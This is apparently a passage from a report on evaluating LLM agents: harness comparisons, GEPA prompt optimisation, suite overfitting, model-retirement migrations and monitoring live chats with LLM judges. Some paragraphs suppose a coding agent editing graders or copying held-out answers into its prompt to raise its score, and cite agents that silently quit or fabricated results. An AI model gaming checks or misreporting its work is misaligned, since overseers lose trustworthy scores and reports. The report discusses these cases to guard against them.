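| Claude Opus 4.6 in | Overall | Finance | Procurement | Software |
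|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 64.41 | 70.35 | 83.35 | 70.95 |
| Cursor | 61.85 | 67.10 | 88.09 | 64.77 |
| GitHub Copilot | 61.31 | 62.12 | 88.09 | 63.07 |
| Codex | 53.45 | 45.99 | 79.00 | 54.74 |

Claude Code was best overall but not in procurement. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from late 2025, varied even more, scoring 39.47 in Claude Code, 47.59 in OpenAI's own Codex and 54.91 in GitHub Copilot. So a model does not always do best in its own developer's product. Replacing Opus 4.6 with Gemini 3 Pro inside Claude Code lowered the score by 13.6 points, a difference about as large as the one from changing the product.

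The smaller differences may be due to chance. *AlphaEval* ran only its best combination three times, and the interval it gives, ±1.83 points, is the standard deviation of those runs. A 95% interval from three runs would be about ±4.5 points. By that measure, the gap between Claude Code and Codex still looks real, but the gap between Claude Code and Cursor could be chance. Opus 4.6 also graded many of the tasks, though its verdicts matched those of two human experts 85% and 90% of the time.

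These products differ in their prompts, tools and handling of long contexts, so the comparison can't show which of those matters. The refund shop also can't expect to gain 11 points by rewriting its own harness. But it can conclude that a disappointing score is no reason to give up on a model, or to train one, before trying changes to the harness.

### Letting software rewrite the prompt

A team with a suite can automate part of the search for better prompts. DSPy, a framework introduced in 2023, lets a developer declare the inputs and outputs of each step in a program and leaves the wording of the prompts to an optimiser. One optimiser, MIPROv2, searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples.

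GEPA works more like the person who read the shop's 38 failures. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe this procedure:

1. Divide the tasks into feedback tasks, from which the optimiser learns, and validation tasks, which it uses to compare prompts. Run the starting prompt on all the validation tasks.
2. Choose a prompt to improve. Each prompt that has the best score on at least one validation task is eligible, unless another prompt does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. The more tasks a prompt leads on, the more likely the software is to choose it.
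3. Run the chosen prompt on a few feedback tasks, and collect the traces, the scores and any explanation from the graders.
4. Give all this to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If it does no better, discard it. If it does better, run it on all the validation tasks and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat until the budget of trials runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average on the validation tasks.

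Step 2 is unusual. If one version of the refund prompt handles deadlines best and another handles consent best, GEPA keeps both and may build on either. In a test on four benchmarks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always building on the current best prompt raised it by only 6.1 points.

GEPA rewrote a prompt for a program that answers questions in two searches. The original was a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The new version instructs the program to use the second search to look for what the first one missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a parish but the question is about the wider region, the program should search for the region.

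Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. On six benchmarks, the small open model Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2 at the start, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 after GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 trials per benchmark and GEPA an average of 3,936. GRPO scored higher on one benchmark, a set of competition maths problems, by 38 to 32.

This is good evidence that a modest number of trials can be more useful for rewriting a prompt than for training, but it doesn't show that prompts beat training in general. The model was small, and the researchers note that others often give GRPO up to hundreds of thousands of trials. GEPA's simpler advantage for the refund shop is that it also works on hosted models. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 65.2, and even a prompt it had written for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points.

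### Do newer models still benefit?

The gains have been less consistent on newer models, which already do much of what an optimised prompt would tell them to do. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) ran GEPA on two reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA on the prompt of a second model that reviews an agent's tool calls.

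| Study | Model or component | Test | Before | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Average of six benchmarks | 45.2 | 54.9 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | GPT-4.1 Mini | Average of six benchmarks | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| *Reinforced Agent* | Reviewer of tool calls | Two parts of a tool-calling benchmark | 91.0 and 87.6 | 92.5 and 90.4 |
| Giummarra and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Maths (MATH-500) | 85.2 | 90.8 |
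| Giummarra and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | Maths (MATH-500) | 82.8 | 90.4 |
| Giummarra and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Questions about documents (HotpotQA) | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| Giummarra and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | Questions about documents (HotpotQA) | 82.2 | 82.2 |

On the last test, HotpotQA, GEPA found nothing better than the one-line prompt it started with, and a carefully handwritten prompt scored 2.4 points lower. HotpotQA had been one of GEPA's great successes in the original study, but there the program had to search for the documents. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model all the relevant paragraphs, which left much less for a better prompt to improve.

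Part of DeepSeek's maths gain came from putting answers in the grader's expected format. The new prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular way. This is an improvement if a customer or another program needs that format, but it doesn't make the model better at maths.

The maths results also show why a team should compare response time and token use as well as quality. For Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA's prompt cut the average response time from 143 to 99 seconds but increased total tokens by 63%, mostly because the prompt was much longer. Similarly, the reviewer's prompt in *Reinforced Agent* grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens for gains of 1.5 and 2.8 points.

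*Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports less encouraging results. A structured prompt search produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy on frontier reasoning models, and a less constrained search sometimes produced a prompt that scored as low as 0.13. When a task depends on knowledge that the model lacks, the paper recommends retrieval or a stronger model instead. For example, if the refund agent has no information about the shop's holiday offer, rewording the prompt won't help until somebody gives the agent the document that describes the offer.

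### Does this count as training?

GEPA is not training in this report's sense, because it does not change the model's weights. It produces text that a person can read, edit or delete, and that the shop can use with another provider.

Optimising a prompt against a suite could still reasonably be called training. Agrawal and colleagues treat prompts and weights as two kinds of "learnable parameters" and divide the data into training, validation and test sets for both. The optimiser fits the prompt to examples and can fit it too closely. One could therefore object that the suite is valuable here only because it has become training data.

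But the same would be true of the shop's manual edits. A person who reads failures, rewords a prompt and keeps the higher-scoring version is doing what GEPA does, only more slowly. If that is training, almost every team trains, and it is no longer true that most teams never do. The narrower definition is more useful because it reflects a practical difference. A team that changes only text doesn't need access to the weights or the means to host its own version of a model. It does need the same precautions against overfitting as a team that trains.

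### How a team can overfit its suite

Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts, each with a true pass rate of 80%, on 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 points. If the scores are independent, the highest of the 20 will on average be nearly 1.9 standard errors above 80%, or about 90%. The shop would think it had gained ten points, but the winning prompt's expected score on 50 fresh tasks would still be 80%.

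With 200 tasks instead of 50, the winner would score about 85%. The inflation is also smaller in practice because the prompts run on the same tasks. A task that is hard for one prompt is usually hard for the others, so their scores tend to rise and fall together.

Giummarra and colleagues used their own results to estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce when choosing the best of several prompts. They took the differences between the winning prompt and the original on each validation task, subtracted the average difference, flipped the signs at random, and recorded the best gain from several such simulated prompts. They repeated this 20,000 times. GEPA's 1.3-point gain for DeepSeek on HotpotQA was below the typical simulated gain of 2.6 points, and it vanished on new tasks. Its 6.0-point gain in maths exceeded 95% of the simulated gains, and most of it remained on new tasks.

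A higher score can mislead even when it isn't due to luck. The same researchers tested SkillOpt, which edits a file of instructions and accepts an edit only if it raises the score on a set of selection tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, the edited file raised the score by 15.6 points on 100 selection tasks but lowered it by 3.2 points on 500 held-out tasks. The starting score during selection was only 62.0, compared with 82.2 for the same model on the held-out tasks without the file. The edit may have fixed a weakness that existed only in the tuning set-up.

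Optimising a prompt can also overfit it to the tasks used for tuning. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used the prompt optimiser GEPA to tune a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, and much of it was lessons about particular tasks. The pass rate on those tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. Across the same tasks and ten new ones, however, the tuned agent passed 54.5% of trials, while the original passed 56.8%.

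That difference is a single trial out of 44. On the ten new tasks alone, the figures imply 7 passes in 20 for the tuned agent and 10 in 20 for the original, which is still weak evidence. The task-specific advice in the prompt is more convincing evidence. Wang and colleagues work for RELAI, and their own product ranked first at every stage of the comparison. Even if one doubts the ranking, the product makes sensible use of a regression suite by rejecting any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do.

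A cautious team keeps the original prompt unless the new one clearly beats it. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) used an optimised set of prompts only if it did better than the original set on 25 validation examples, then tested the choice on examples the optimiser had never used. With only 25 examples, many prompts will pass the first check by luck, so a team needs the second to tell whether the new prompts are better.

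### Agents that improve other agents

Coding agents can now take over more of the cycle. At Anthropic's 2026 developer conference, Ryhl (2026) of Parahelp spoke in *You should build evaluation engineers instead of evaluation sets* about designing evals that Claude Code can "hill climb" by making changes and keeping those that raise the score. Ryhl considers current methods inadequate for agents that work for hours on complex tasks.

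Wang and colleagues list several related products. LangSmith Engine, which the software company LangChain introduced in May 2026, groups failures in live traces and proposes graders and fixes. Anthropic's "Dreaming" consolidates an agent's past sessions. This changes the agent's memory rather than its prompt, but the shop should still run the suite after each change. According to Wang and colleagues, most such products check for regressions only after proposing an update, if they check at all.

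If the refund shop let a coding agent improve its prompt, it would have to protect the suite from that agent too. With access to the suite, the agent could edit the graders to raise the score without improving anything, or read the held-out tasks and write their answers into the prompt. The shop should store the graders and held-out tasks where the agent can't access them, and show it only the total score on the held-out tasks.

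An agent that repeatedly sees only the total score on the held-out tasks can still overfit to them. If it submits 20 prompts and keeps the one with the best held-out score, it repeats the earlier overfitting example with a different set of tasks. The shop can limit this by checking only the final candidate, and by moving old held-out tasks into the working set as it replaces them with new ones from recent customer conversations.

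## How does a suite help when the model is replaced?

The shop tuned its prompt to one model, whether by hand or with an optimiser, and the provider will eventually withdraw that model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires old models to make capacity for new ones. The forum thread *Deprecation notice* reproduces a 2026 email in which OpenAI told customers that its reasons were to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models.

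The notice customers get varies a lot. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) summarises the policies of the three largest providers, and the providers' own pages show how they apply those policies.

| Provider | Promised minimum notice | Recent example | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Opus 4.5: 60 days, ending 22 January 2027 | Requests fail |
| OpenAI | Six months; three for specialised models; as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: three months, ending 14 January 2027 | Requests fail |
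| Google | Two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days, ending 1 December 2026 | Requests go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

OpenAI allows itself to retire models faster when safety or compliance requires it. One thread title on OpenAI's developer forum still describes the GPT-4.1 shutdown as "without required notice", and in another thread a user asks the company to wait for a "genuine behavioral replacement". Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview 11 days after announcing the shutdown.

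Google also sometimes redirects requests instead of rejecting them. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash eight weeks later, on 8 October. This avoids an outage, but an agent whose owner missed the announcement is now running on a model that nobody has tested it with.

### Why the old prompt can fail on a stronger model

A prompt contains the instructions its author had to write for one particular model. It leaves out whatever that model did correctly without instructions, and a new model may do those things differently.

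*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at Tursio, whose search software turns ordinary questions into database queries. Tursio built the software on GPT-4-32k in 2023. After OpenAI announced that model's retirement, Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI soon retired that model too, with three months' notice, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1. The old prompts passed all of Tursio's regression tests on GPT-4-32k, but only 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1.

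GPT-4.1 often failed to sort results by date when a question asked about a trend "over time", because it had no instruction to do so. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1 had warned developers that the model follows instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated rules. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes printed messages such as "could not find", which Tursio's software couldn't read because it expected only a query.

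Tursio rewrote its prompts to make those rules explicit. The old prompt for extracting search filters had a few short instructions and some examples. The new version also tells the model to infer columns that the question only implies, and it specifies what to return when there are no filters. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

Tursio had also tuned the old prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test, so another model could only match or fall below that score. The drop to 98% is therefore good evidence that the prompts needed work, but not that GPT-4.1 was a worse model. The return to 100% has a similar weakness, because Tursio revised the new prompts against the tests they had failed. Tripathi and colleagues recognise that regression tests protect only the current workload. They compiled another 110 questions from production use,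 at three levels of difficulty, but report no scores on them.

### Moving the refund agent to a new model

Tursio's procedure is to run the tests on the new model, update the prompts behind the failures, and repeat until everything passes. With a few additions, the refund shop could do the same:

1. Discard candidate models that cost too much, are unavailable where the shop needs them, or can't produce the output format that its software expects.
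2. Run the current prompt on the old and new models on the same day, with five trials of each task.
3. Read the trials of tasks that used to pass and now fail, and sort them by cause.
4. Adapt the prompt, using the working tasks and the provider's migration guide.
5. Rerun the whole suite, including the held-out tasks.
6. Compare cost and response time as well as quality.
7. Send a small share of real chats to the new model, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong.

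The sorting in step 3 matters because the failures need different repairs. These are some that the shop might find:

| What happens on the new model | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Every request fails because it sets a temperature | The API no longer accepts that setting | Delete the setting |
| Dana answers "go ahead", and the agent keeps asking for a yes | The model takes "explicit yes" literally | List the kinds of reply that count |
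| The agent asks for name and postcode together, and the simulated customer gives only the name | The simulated customer is unrealistic | Correct the task |
| The agent refunds a stranger who knows Dana's postcode | The model is too trusting | Add a check in code, or choose another model |

Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it return an error.

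For step 6, the shop should compare the cost of a whole chat, because the price per token can be misleading. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google will redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December 2026. Both cost the same per token, but Google warns that Carbon may use more tokens to reason about complex tasks, which would raise the cost and the waiting time.

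Step 7 is slow. If the shop has 400 chats a day and sends 5% of them to the new model, that model gets 20 a day and would take ten days to reach the 200 trials per version needed to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. Both models also have to be running during this step, so the shop has to start well before the old one's retirement date.

The shop may also have to replace the model that acts as its judge or plays its customers. If it changes the judge and the agent's model together, a higher score could simply mean the new judge is more lenient. The shop should keep the judge fixed during the comparison, then test a new judge on sessions people have already marked.

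### Separating the model's effect from the prompt's

By the end of this procedure, the shop has changed both the model and the prompt. To find out what each change did, it can run all four combinations while the old model is still available. Suppose it gets these pass rates:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 90% | 86% |
| **New model** | 84% | 94% |

If the shop had compared only the old model and prompt with the new model and prompt, it would have seen a gain of four points. The full table shows that switching only the model lowers the score by six points, and that the new prompt then raises it by ten. The same prompt lowers the old model's score by four points, so the prompt's effect depends on the model, a dependence statisticians call an interaction.

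The shop should also store the model name and the prompt together, so that it can undo a bad release by restoring both. If it went back to the old model but kept the new prompt, the pass rate would be 86%, which is worse than before the migration.

If the table had shown that the new prompt helped both models equally, the shop would know that it could have had the improvement months earlier with the old model.

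### Replacing Claude 3 Haiku at Verint

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a model migration at Verint, a company that sells customer-service software. Its question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for call-centre staff who need an answer while a customer waits. The model has to answer each question using only the source documents it is given, or respond that it can't. The system used Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic was about to retire. Verint has to replace a model about once a year, in every product that uses it.

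Eleven models met Verint's conditions on price, privacy, licensing and availability. The researchers tested them on 200 questions from the public benchmark HotpotQA and on Verint's own set of 51 customer-service questions. They dropped a third set because it had produced too few wrong answers to test the automatic measures.

Those measures needed testing because some were poor. Three assessors marked a random sample of answers without seeing the automatic verdicts, and compared them with five measures. One off-the-shelf measure, which checks whether the sources support an answer, passed an estimated 75% of the wrong answers on Verint's questions and 90% on HotpotQA. The best measure was an LLM judge that read the full source documents as well as the expected answer:

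| | Correct answers that the judge passed | Wrong answers that the judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| Verint's questions | 37 of 40 | 5 of 14 |
| HotpotQA | 52 of 58 | 0 of 8 |

The assessors disagreed at first. When an answer listed only some of the benefits available after redundancy, two called it correct and one called it incomplete. They settled on a rule that if a question asks for a list, the answer must contain every item. In another case, one assessor misread the source and marked a wrong answer as correct.

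With only 14 wrong answers to go on, the judge's error rate on Verint's questions is very uncertain. The researchers estimated it at 37.5%, with a 90% interval from 19% to 58%, and carried that uncertainty into the comparison of models:

1. Draw a plausible pair of rates at random: *t*, the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and *f*, the share of wrong answers that it passes.
2. Convert each verdict into a probability that the answer is correct. For a pass this is *t*/(*t* + *f*), and for a fail it is (1 − *t*)/(2 − *t* − *f*).
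3. Average these probabilities for each model, take the difference between the two models, and add random variation for the limited number of questions.
4. Repeat many times. The middle 90% of the differences forms the interval.

On Verint's questions, *t* is about 0.905 and *f* about 0.375, so a pass counts as 0.71 of a correct answer and a fail as 0.13. The formulas assume that an answer is as likely to be wrong as right before the judge's verdict. But the assessors had found 40 of 54 answers correct, so the method probably makes the differences between models look smaller than they are. The method also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model.

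Some of the results, compared with Claude 3 Haiku, were:

| Model | Gain in correct answers, Verint's questions (90% interval) | Gain on HotpotQA | Typical response time, Verint's questions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | | | 1.06 s | Retiring |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8 points (6.5 to 19.9) | 8.2 | 1.10 s | Expensive, and missing from several regions |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.9 (4.6 to 15.8) | 7.2 | 1.89 s | Too slow |
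| Qwen3-32B | 9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | 6.4 | 0.62 s | Main replacement |
| Nova 2 Lite | 4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | 4.8 | 0.59 s | Used where customers upload files |
| Nova Lite | 0.7 (−4.8 to 6.4) | 2.4 | 0.41 s | Gain too uncertain |

Verint chose Qwen3-32B, which wasn't the most accurate model but was cheaper and faster than the old one, Claude 3 Haiku, and gave more correct answers. It was also available in every region. Nova Lite may have been as good as the old model, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have ruled out usable candidates because their test sets were small. Two open models from OpenAI failed earlier because they couldn't reliably produce the XML format that Verint's software reads.

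The researchers tried new prompts only after comparing the models. For Nova 2 Lite, they tested two prompts written by hand, one from Amazon's prompt optimiser and two from MIPROv2. None was clearly better than the prompt Verint had written for Claude 3 Haiku. With one of the MIPROv2 prompts, the model scored 8.0 points higher on Verint's questions, but it refused to answer 7.5% of them, up from 2.1%, and its score on HotpotQA did not improve.

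Casey and colleagues changed the model first, so they could attribute most of the improvement to the models. Qwen3-32B is a partial exception. It too had trouble with the XML format until they added examples to its prompt, so its gain includes the effect of those examples.

Verint's old prompt transferred well, but Tursio's didn't. One likely reason is that Verint's task, answering from supplied documents, is less ambiguous than Tursio's, which is translating a vague question into a database query. A team can't know in advance whether its own prompt will transfer, but it can find out with little effort by running the old prompt on the new model.

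The judge in this study was Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired from its own API in June 2026, about two months after the study appeared. Verint can reuse the assessors' marks to test a successor, and again when that model is replaced.

### What open-source projects do when a model retires

Kim searched GitHub for code changes that moved software off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The search found 5,139 changes from 2024 to 2026 that matched an official retirement, and 3,933 of them involved models that had already been shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 and judged that only 62% were real migrations, so Kim adjusted the overall estimates accordingly.

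An estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date, though not all of these projects had broken. Of the late migrations in the checked sample, 40% repaired a failing product and 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure. The notice period seems to matter, since 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with about 13% for an OpenAI interface that had a year's notice. Customers of that interface had to rewrite code, which may also have made them plan ahead.

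Some failures were hard to notice. In one project that identified dog breeds, the code caught the error from the retired model and returned a default answer, so it labeled every dog a golden retriever.

The amount of new code depended on the kind of software:

| Kind of software | Migrations | Median lines added | Median files changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3,056 | 6 | 2 |
| Agents and tools | 506 | 63 | 5 |
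| Retrieval | 307 | 155 | 7 |
| Fine-tuned models | 62 | 693 | 14 |

In the smaller group that people had checked, the median was 7 lines of code for prompt-only software and between 224 and 411 for the other three kinds. Prompt-only software is clearly the easiest to move, but the ranking of the others is less certain. Lines of code also don't measure how much checking a migration needs. The refund shop can change its model name in one line and still need a week to check how the new model behaves.

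Few projects left signs of such checking. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, 11% of the changes added a line of testing code, and 16% edited a test file. About 8% altered a prompt. A developer can run an existing suite without mentioning or editing it, so the true share that tested is probably higher than 4.5%. Many open-source projects also have no paying users to protect. Even so, most of these developers appear to have replaced the model name without testing the new model.

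A suite wouldn't have prevented most of the late migrations. It runs normally on the old model until the day of the shutdown, and then every task fails at once. The shop also needs advance warning of the date, for example from a weekly check of the `shutdown_date` field that OpenAI's API now gives for some models.

### Does a suite cut upgrades from weeks to days?

Anthropic claims that teams without evals face weeks of testing when a better model comes out, while competitors with evals can upgrade in days. It gives no data for this, and it benefits when customers adopt its new models quickly. Its announcement for the webinar *Evals for AI Agents* (2026) adds that most teams shipping agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product. The announcement gives no figures either, though the low confidence that companies reported in *AlphaEval*'s survey is consistent with this claim.

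Two companies' experiences give the claim some support. Descript's engineers built a suite by replaying real users' video projects. The suite measures quality, cost, response time and errors in under six hours each time they change models, according to the summary of their talk in Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026). Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and its testbed and procedure cut that to a couple of weeks.

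Neither company reports how long the same migration would have taken without a suite. Tursio's staff had also learned from their first attempt, and Tripathi and colleagues still describe the effort as significant. Descript's six hours cover only the measurement, not any prompt changes or staged release afterward. The evidence makes it plausible that a suite lets a team decide within days whether a model is worth adopting. The whole upgrade would probably take longer if the prompt needs rewriting or the team wants to watch the new model on a small share of real chats first.

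Fast testing has become more valuable as models' lifetimes have shortened. A team that took eight weeks to test Gemini 3.7 Flash would have finished on the day Google began redirecting its requests.

### When the suite misjudges the new model

A team can miss an improvement if its suite's tasks are too easy. Suppose the refund agent already passes 98% of its regression trials. A new model that makes half as many mistakes will score 99%, and the shop would need thousands of trials to distinguish that one-point gain from chance. Anthropic calls a suite saturated when the agent passes every solvable task.

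Anthropic reports that Qodo, a startup that makes code-review software, was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests had the model write code in a single attempt, while the model had improved mainly at longer and more complex work. Qodo then built new tests in which the model works as an agent, and these showed the progress more clearly. Anthropic, which sells the model, gives no scores from either set of tests.

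To avoid Qodo's mistake, the refund shop has to keep its capability suite hard. One task might involve a customer who is returning parts of three orders, one of them a gift, and has already sent one parcel back. The shop wouldn't release a feature that depends on such cases yet, but it could run them on each new model to see when the feature becomes practical.

A faulty test environment can also make a new model look better than it is. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a case from Marius Buleandra of Anthropic. He was testing an AI data analyst, and a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points. Before sending the result to Anthropic's researchers, he read the transcripts. The new model tended to add a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows returned, to its database queries, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra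 fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

The difference was real and would have recurred in every run, so more trials wouldn't have revealed that the explanation for it was wrong. The refund shop could face a similar problem if its test copy of the order system crashed whenever an agent requested a customer's full history. A model that asked for only the last ten orders would score higher. That habit is an advantage if the live system crashes in the same way, but if only the copy does, the shop might pay for a new model when it needed to fix its test software.

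## What does production monitoring add?

Even with a careful test copy, the shop's suite contains only customers that somebody invented or copied from past chats. Real customers behave differently from simulated ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, and the same agent then ran with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

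Most of the simulators were too easy to serve. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and brief in 1%, while people were polite in 15% and brief in 29%. Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that using a different model to play the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulators were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

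Even the people in these studies were acting out requests that a researcher had written. The shop needs live chats to discover that gift recipients have started writing in. It can also see what customers actually do afterward, such as whether they write again within a week or dispute the charge with the bank.

Customers' opinions matter too, but they can't replace a check against the expected database. Zhou and colleagues' participants judged that 70.6% of the chats that failed τ-bench were successes, and that 33% of those that passed were failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement reflects faults in the benchmark, but a customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids will also call the chat a success.

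### Setting up monitoring

The shop could monitor its agent like this:

1. Record a trace of every chat, labelled with the version of each part that produced it.
2. Run cheap code checks on every chat.
3. Have an LLM judge grade a sample of chats, or all of them.
4. Attach complaints, repeat contacts and disputed charges to the trace as they arrive.
5. Alert someone when a failure rate rises by more than chance would explain.
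6. Each week, have a person read some chats, including a few picked at random.

Badagi and colleagues recommend that the labels record the model version and its configuration, the prompt version and any text inserted at run time, and the documents the agent retrieved. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) also keeps the tool definitions, the sampling and reasoning settings, timestamps and session identifiers, so that a team can replay the requests later. With these labels, the shop can compare failure rates between releases and, if refunds went wrong on Tuesday, check which prompt the agent was using.

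Live chats have no expected database, but some graders don't need one. Code can check that `find_customer` succeeded before `issue_refund`, or that a refund exists whenever the agent said it had made one. These checks are best at finding things the agent failed to do. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports that a completion check caught all seven runs in which an agent silently gave up, while monitors of the agent's behaviour caught only one of three fabrications. The numbers are tiny, but the difference makes sense. If the agent refunds $46 for Dana's $64 lamp, nothing in the conversation looks odd, and a grader has to consult the order record to find the mistake.

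Judging every chat may be cheaper than it sounds. In the experiments in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), one call to a strong judge cost about $0.0016 for an item of roughly 600 tokens. A refund chat is longer, but even at ten times that price, judging 400 chats a day would cost about $6. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) keeps the cost down by limiting the length of the trace and diagnosing it in a single call. For a small shop, finding someone with time to check the judge's verdicts is harder than paying for the calls.

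### Choosing which chats to read

If 1% of chats fail in some way, a random sample of 50 chats has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>) of including at least one failure. The shop would need to read about 300 chats for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Targeted sampling improves the odds. If the shop can pick out a group of chats in which 10% fail, a batch of 50 will almost certainly include a failure. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, compare five ways of choosing:

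| Method | Example for the refund agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any 50 chats from last week | Rare failures |
| Clustering | A few chats from each group of similar requests | Differences that the grouping ignores |
| Extreme values | The longest chats, or those with the most tool calls | Short chats with wrong answers |
| Classifier | Chats that the consent judge failed | Failures that nobody has taught the judge to recognise |
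| Feedback | Chats that a customer complained about | Problems that customers do not notice or report |

They advise starting with the more exploratory methods and keeping some random chats in every batch, because targeted methods mostly find the kinds of failure a team already knows about.

Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, tested a way to choose which agent traces to review without calling a model. Their software looks for signs such as a customer rephrasing a request or asking for a human, or an agent repeating the same tool call. It also looks for customers saying thanks, because good chats can be instructive too. Three annotators, who did not know how each trace had been chosen, judged that 82 of 100 traces chosen by these signs gave a developer at least one plausible idea for improving the agent, compared with 74 of 100 chosen for having at least ten customer messages and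 54 of 100 chosen at random.

The eight-point lead over picking long chats is not statistically significant. The traces also came from τ-bench's simulated customers, who show less frustration than people do. The shop can therefore reasonably start by picking long chats.

A targeted batch does not show how common failures are overall. Suppose 600 of the month's 12,000 chats include a request for a human. The shop reads 50 of these and finds ten failures, then reads 50 of the other 11,400 and finds one. Failures make up 11% of the chats it read, but an estimate for all chats has to weight each group by its size, which gives (600 × 20% + 11,400 × 2%) / 12,000, or 2.9%. This estimate is very rough because most of it comes from the single failure in the second group.

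### Correcting the judge's count

The share of live chats that a judge flags is not the share that fail, because the judge misses some failures and flags some good chats. Suppose the judge flags 12% of chats. In the shop's earlier comparison with human verdicts, it caught 80% of failures and cleared 95% of good chats, so it wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. If the true failure rate is *f*, then

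Solving 0.12 = 0.80*f* + 0.05(1 − *f*) for *f* gives *f* = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%.

Statisticians have described this correction since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge. If the shop measured the judge on 100 failed and 100 good chats, then ran it on 1,000 live ones, the paper's formula gives a 95% interval from about 2% to 15%. Running the judge on more live chats would barely narrow this interval, because nearly 80% of the variance comes from measuring false alarms on only 100 good chats. The shop should label more good chats instead.

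The correction also assumes that the judge is as accurate now as when the shop tested it. In each row below, the agent's true failure rate is still 9.3%, and the shop still uses the old figures in the formula:

| What happens to the judge | Chats flagged | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.0% | 9.3% |
| It clears 90% of good chats instead of 95% | 16.5% | 15.4% |
| It catches 60% of failures instead of 80% | 10.1% | 6.8% |

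In the second row, the shop might roll back a good prompt, and in the third, it might believe there was an improvement when there wasn't.

A judge's accuracy can change when its provider updates the model. To detect this, Li uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the current judge regularly grades again. The agent cannot affect these items, so if the verdicts on them change, the judge has changed. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs.

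A team that runs an ordinary test for a change after every new result will eventually find one by chance. Li did this at the 5% level and got false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method instead accumulates evidence as results arrive, like the sequential test described earlier, so its limit on false alarms holds however often the team checks.

Drift has a second cause that anchors cannot detect. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people because the cases change. The shop's consent judge might handle ordinary refunds well but fail to identify whose agreement counts when the customer is returning a gift. Its verdicts on last summer's anchors would stay the same, so the shop also needs fresh human labels.

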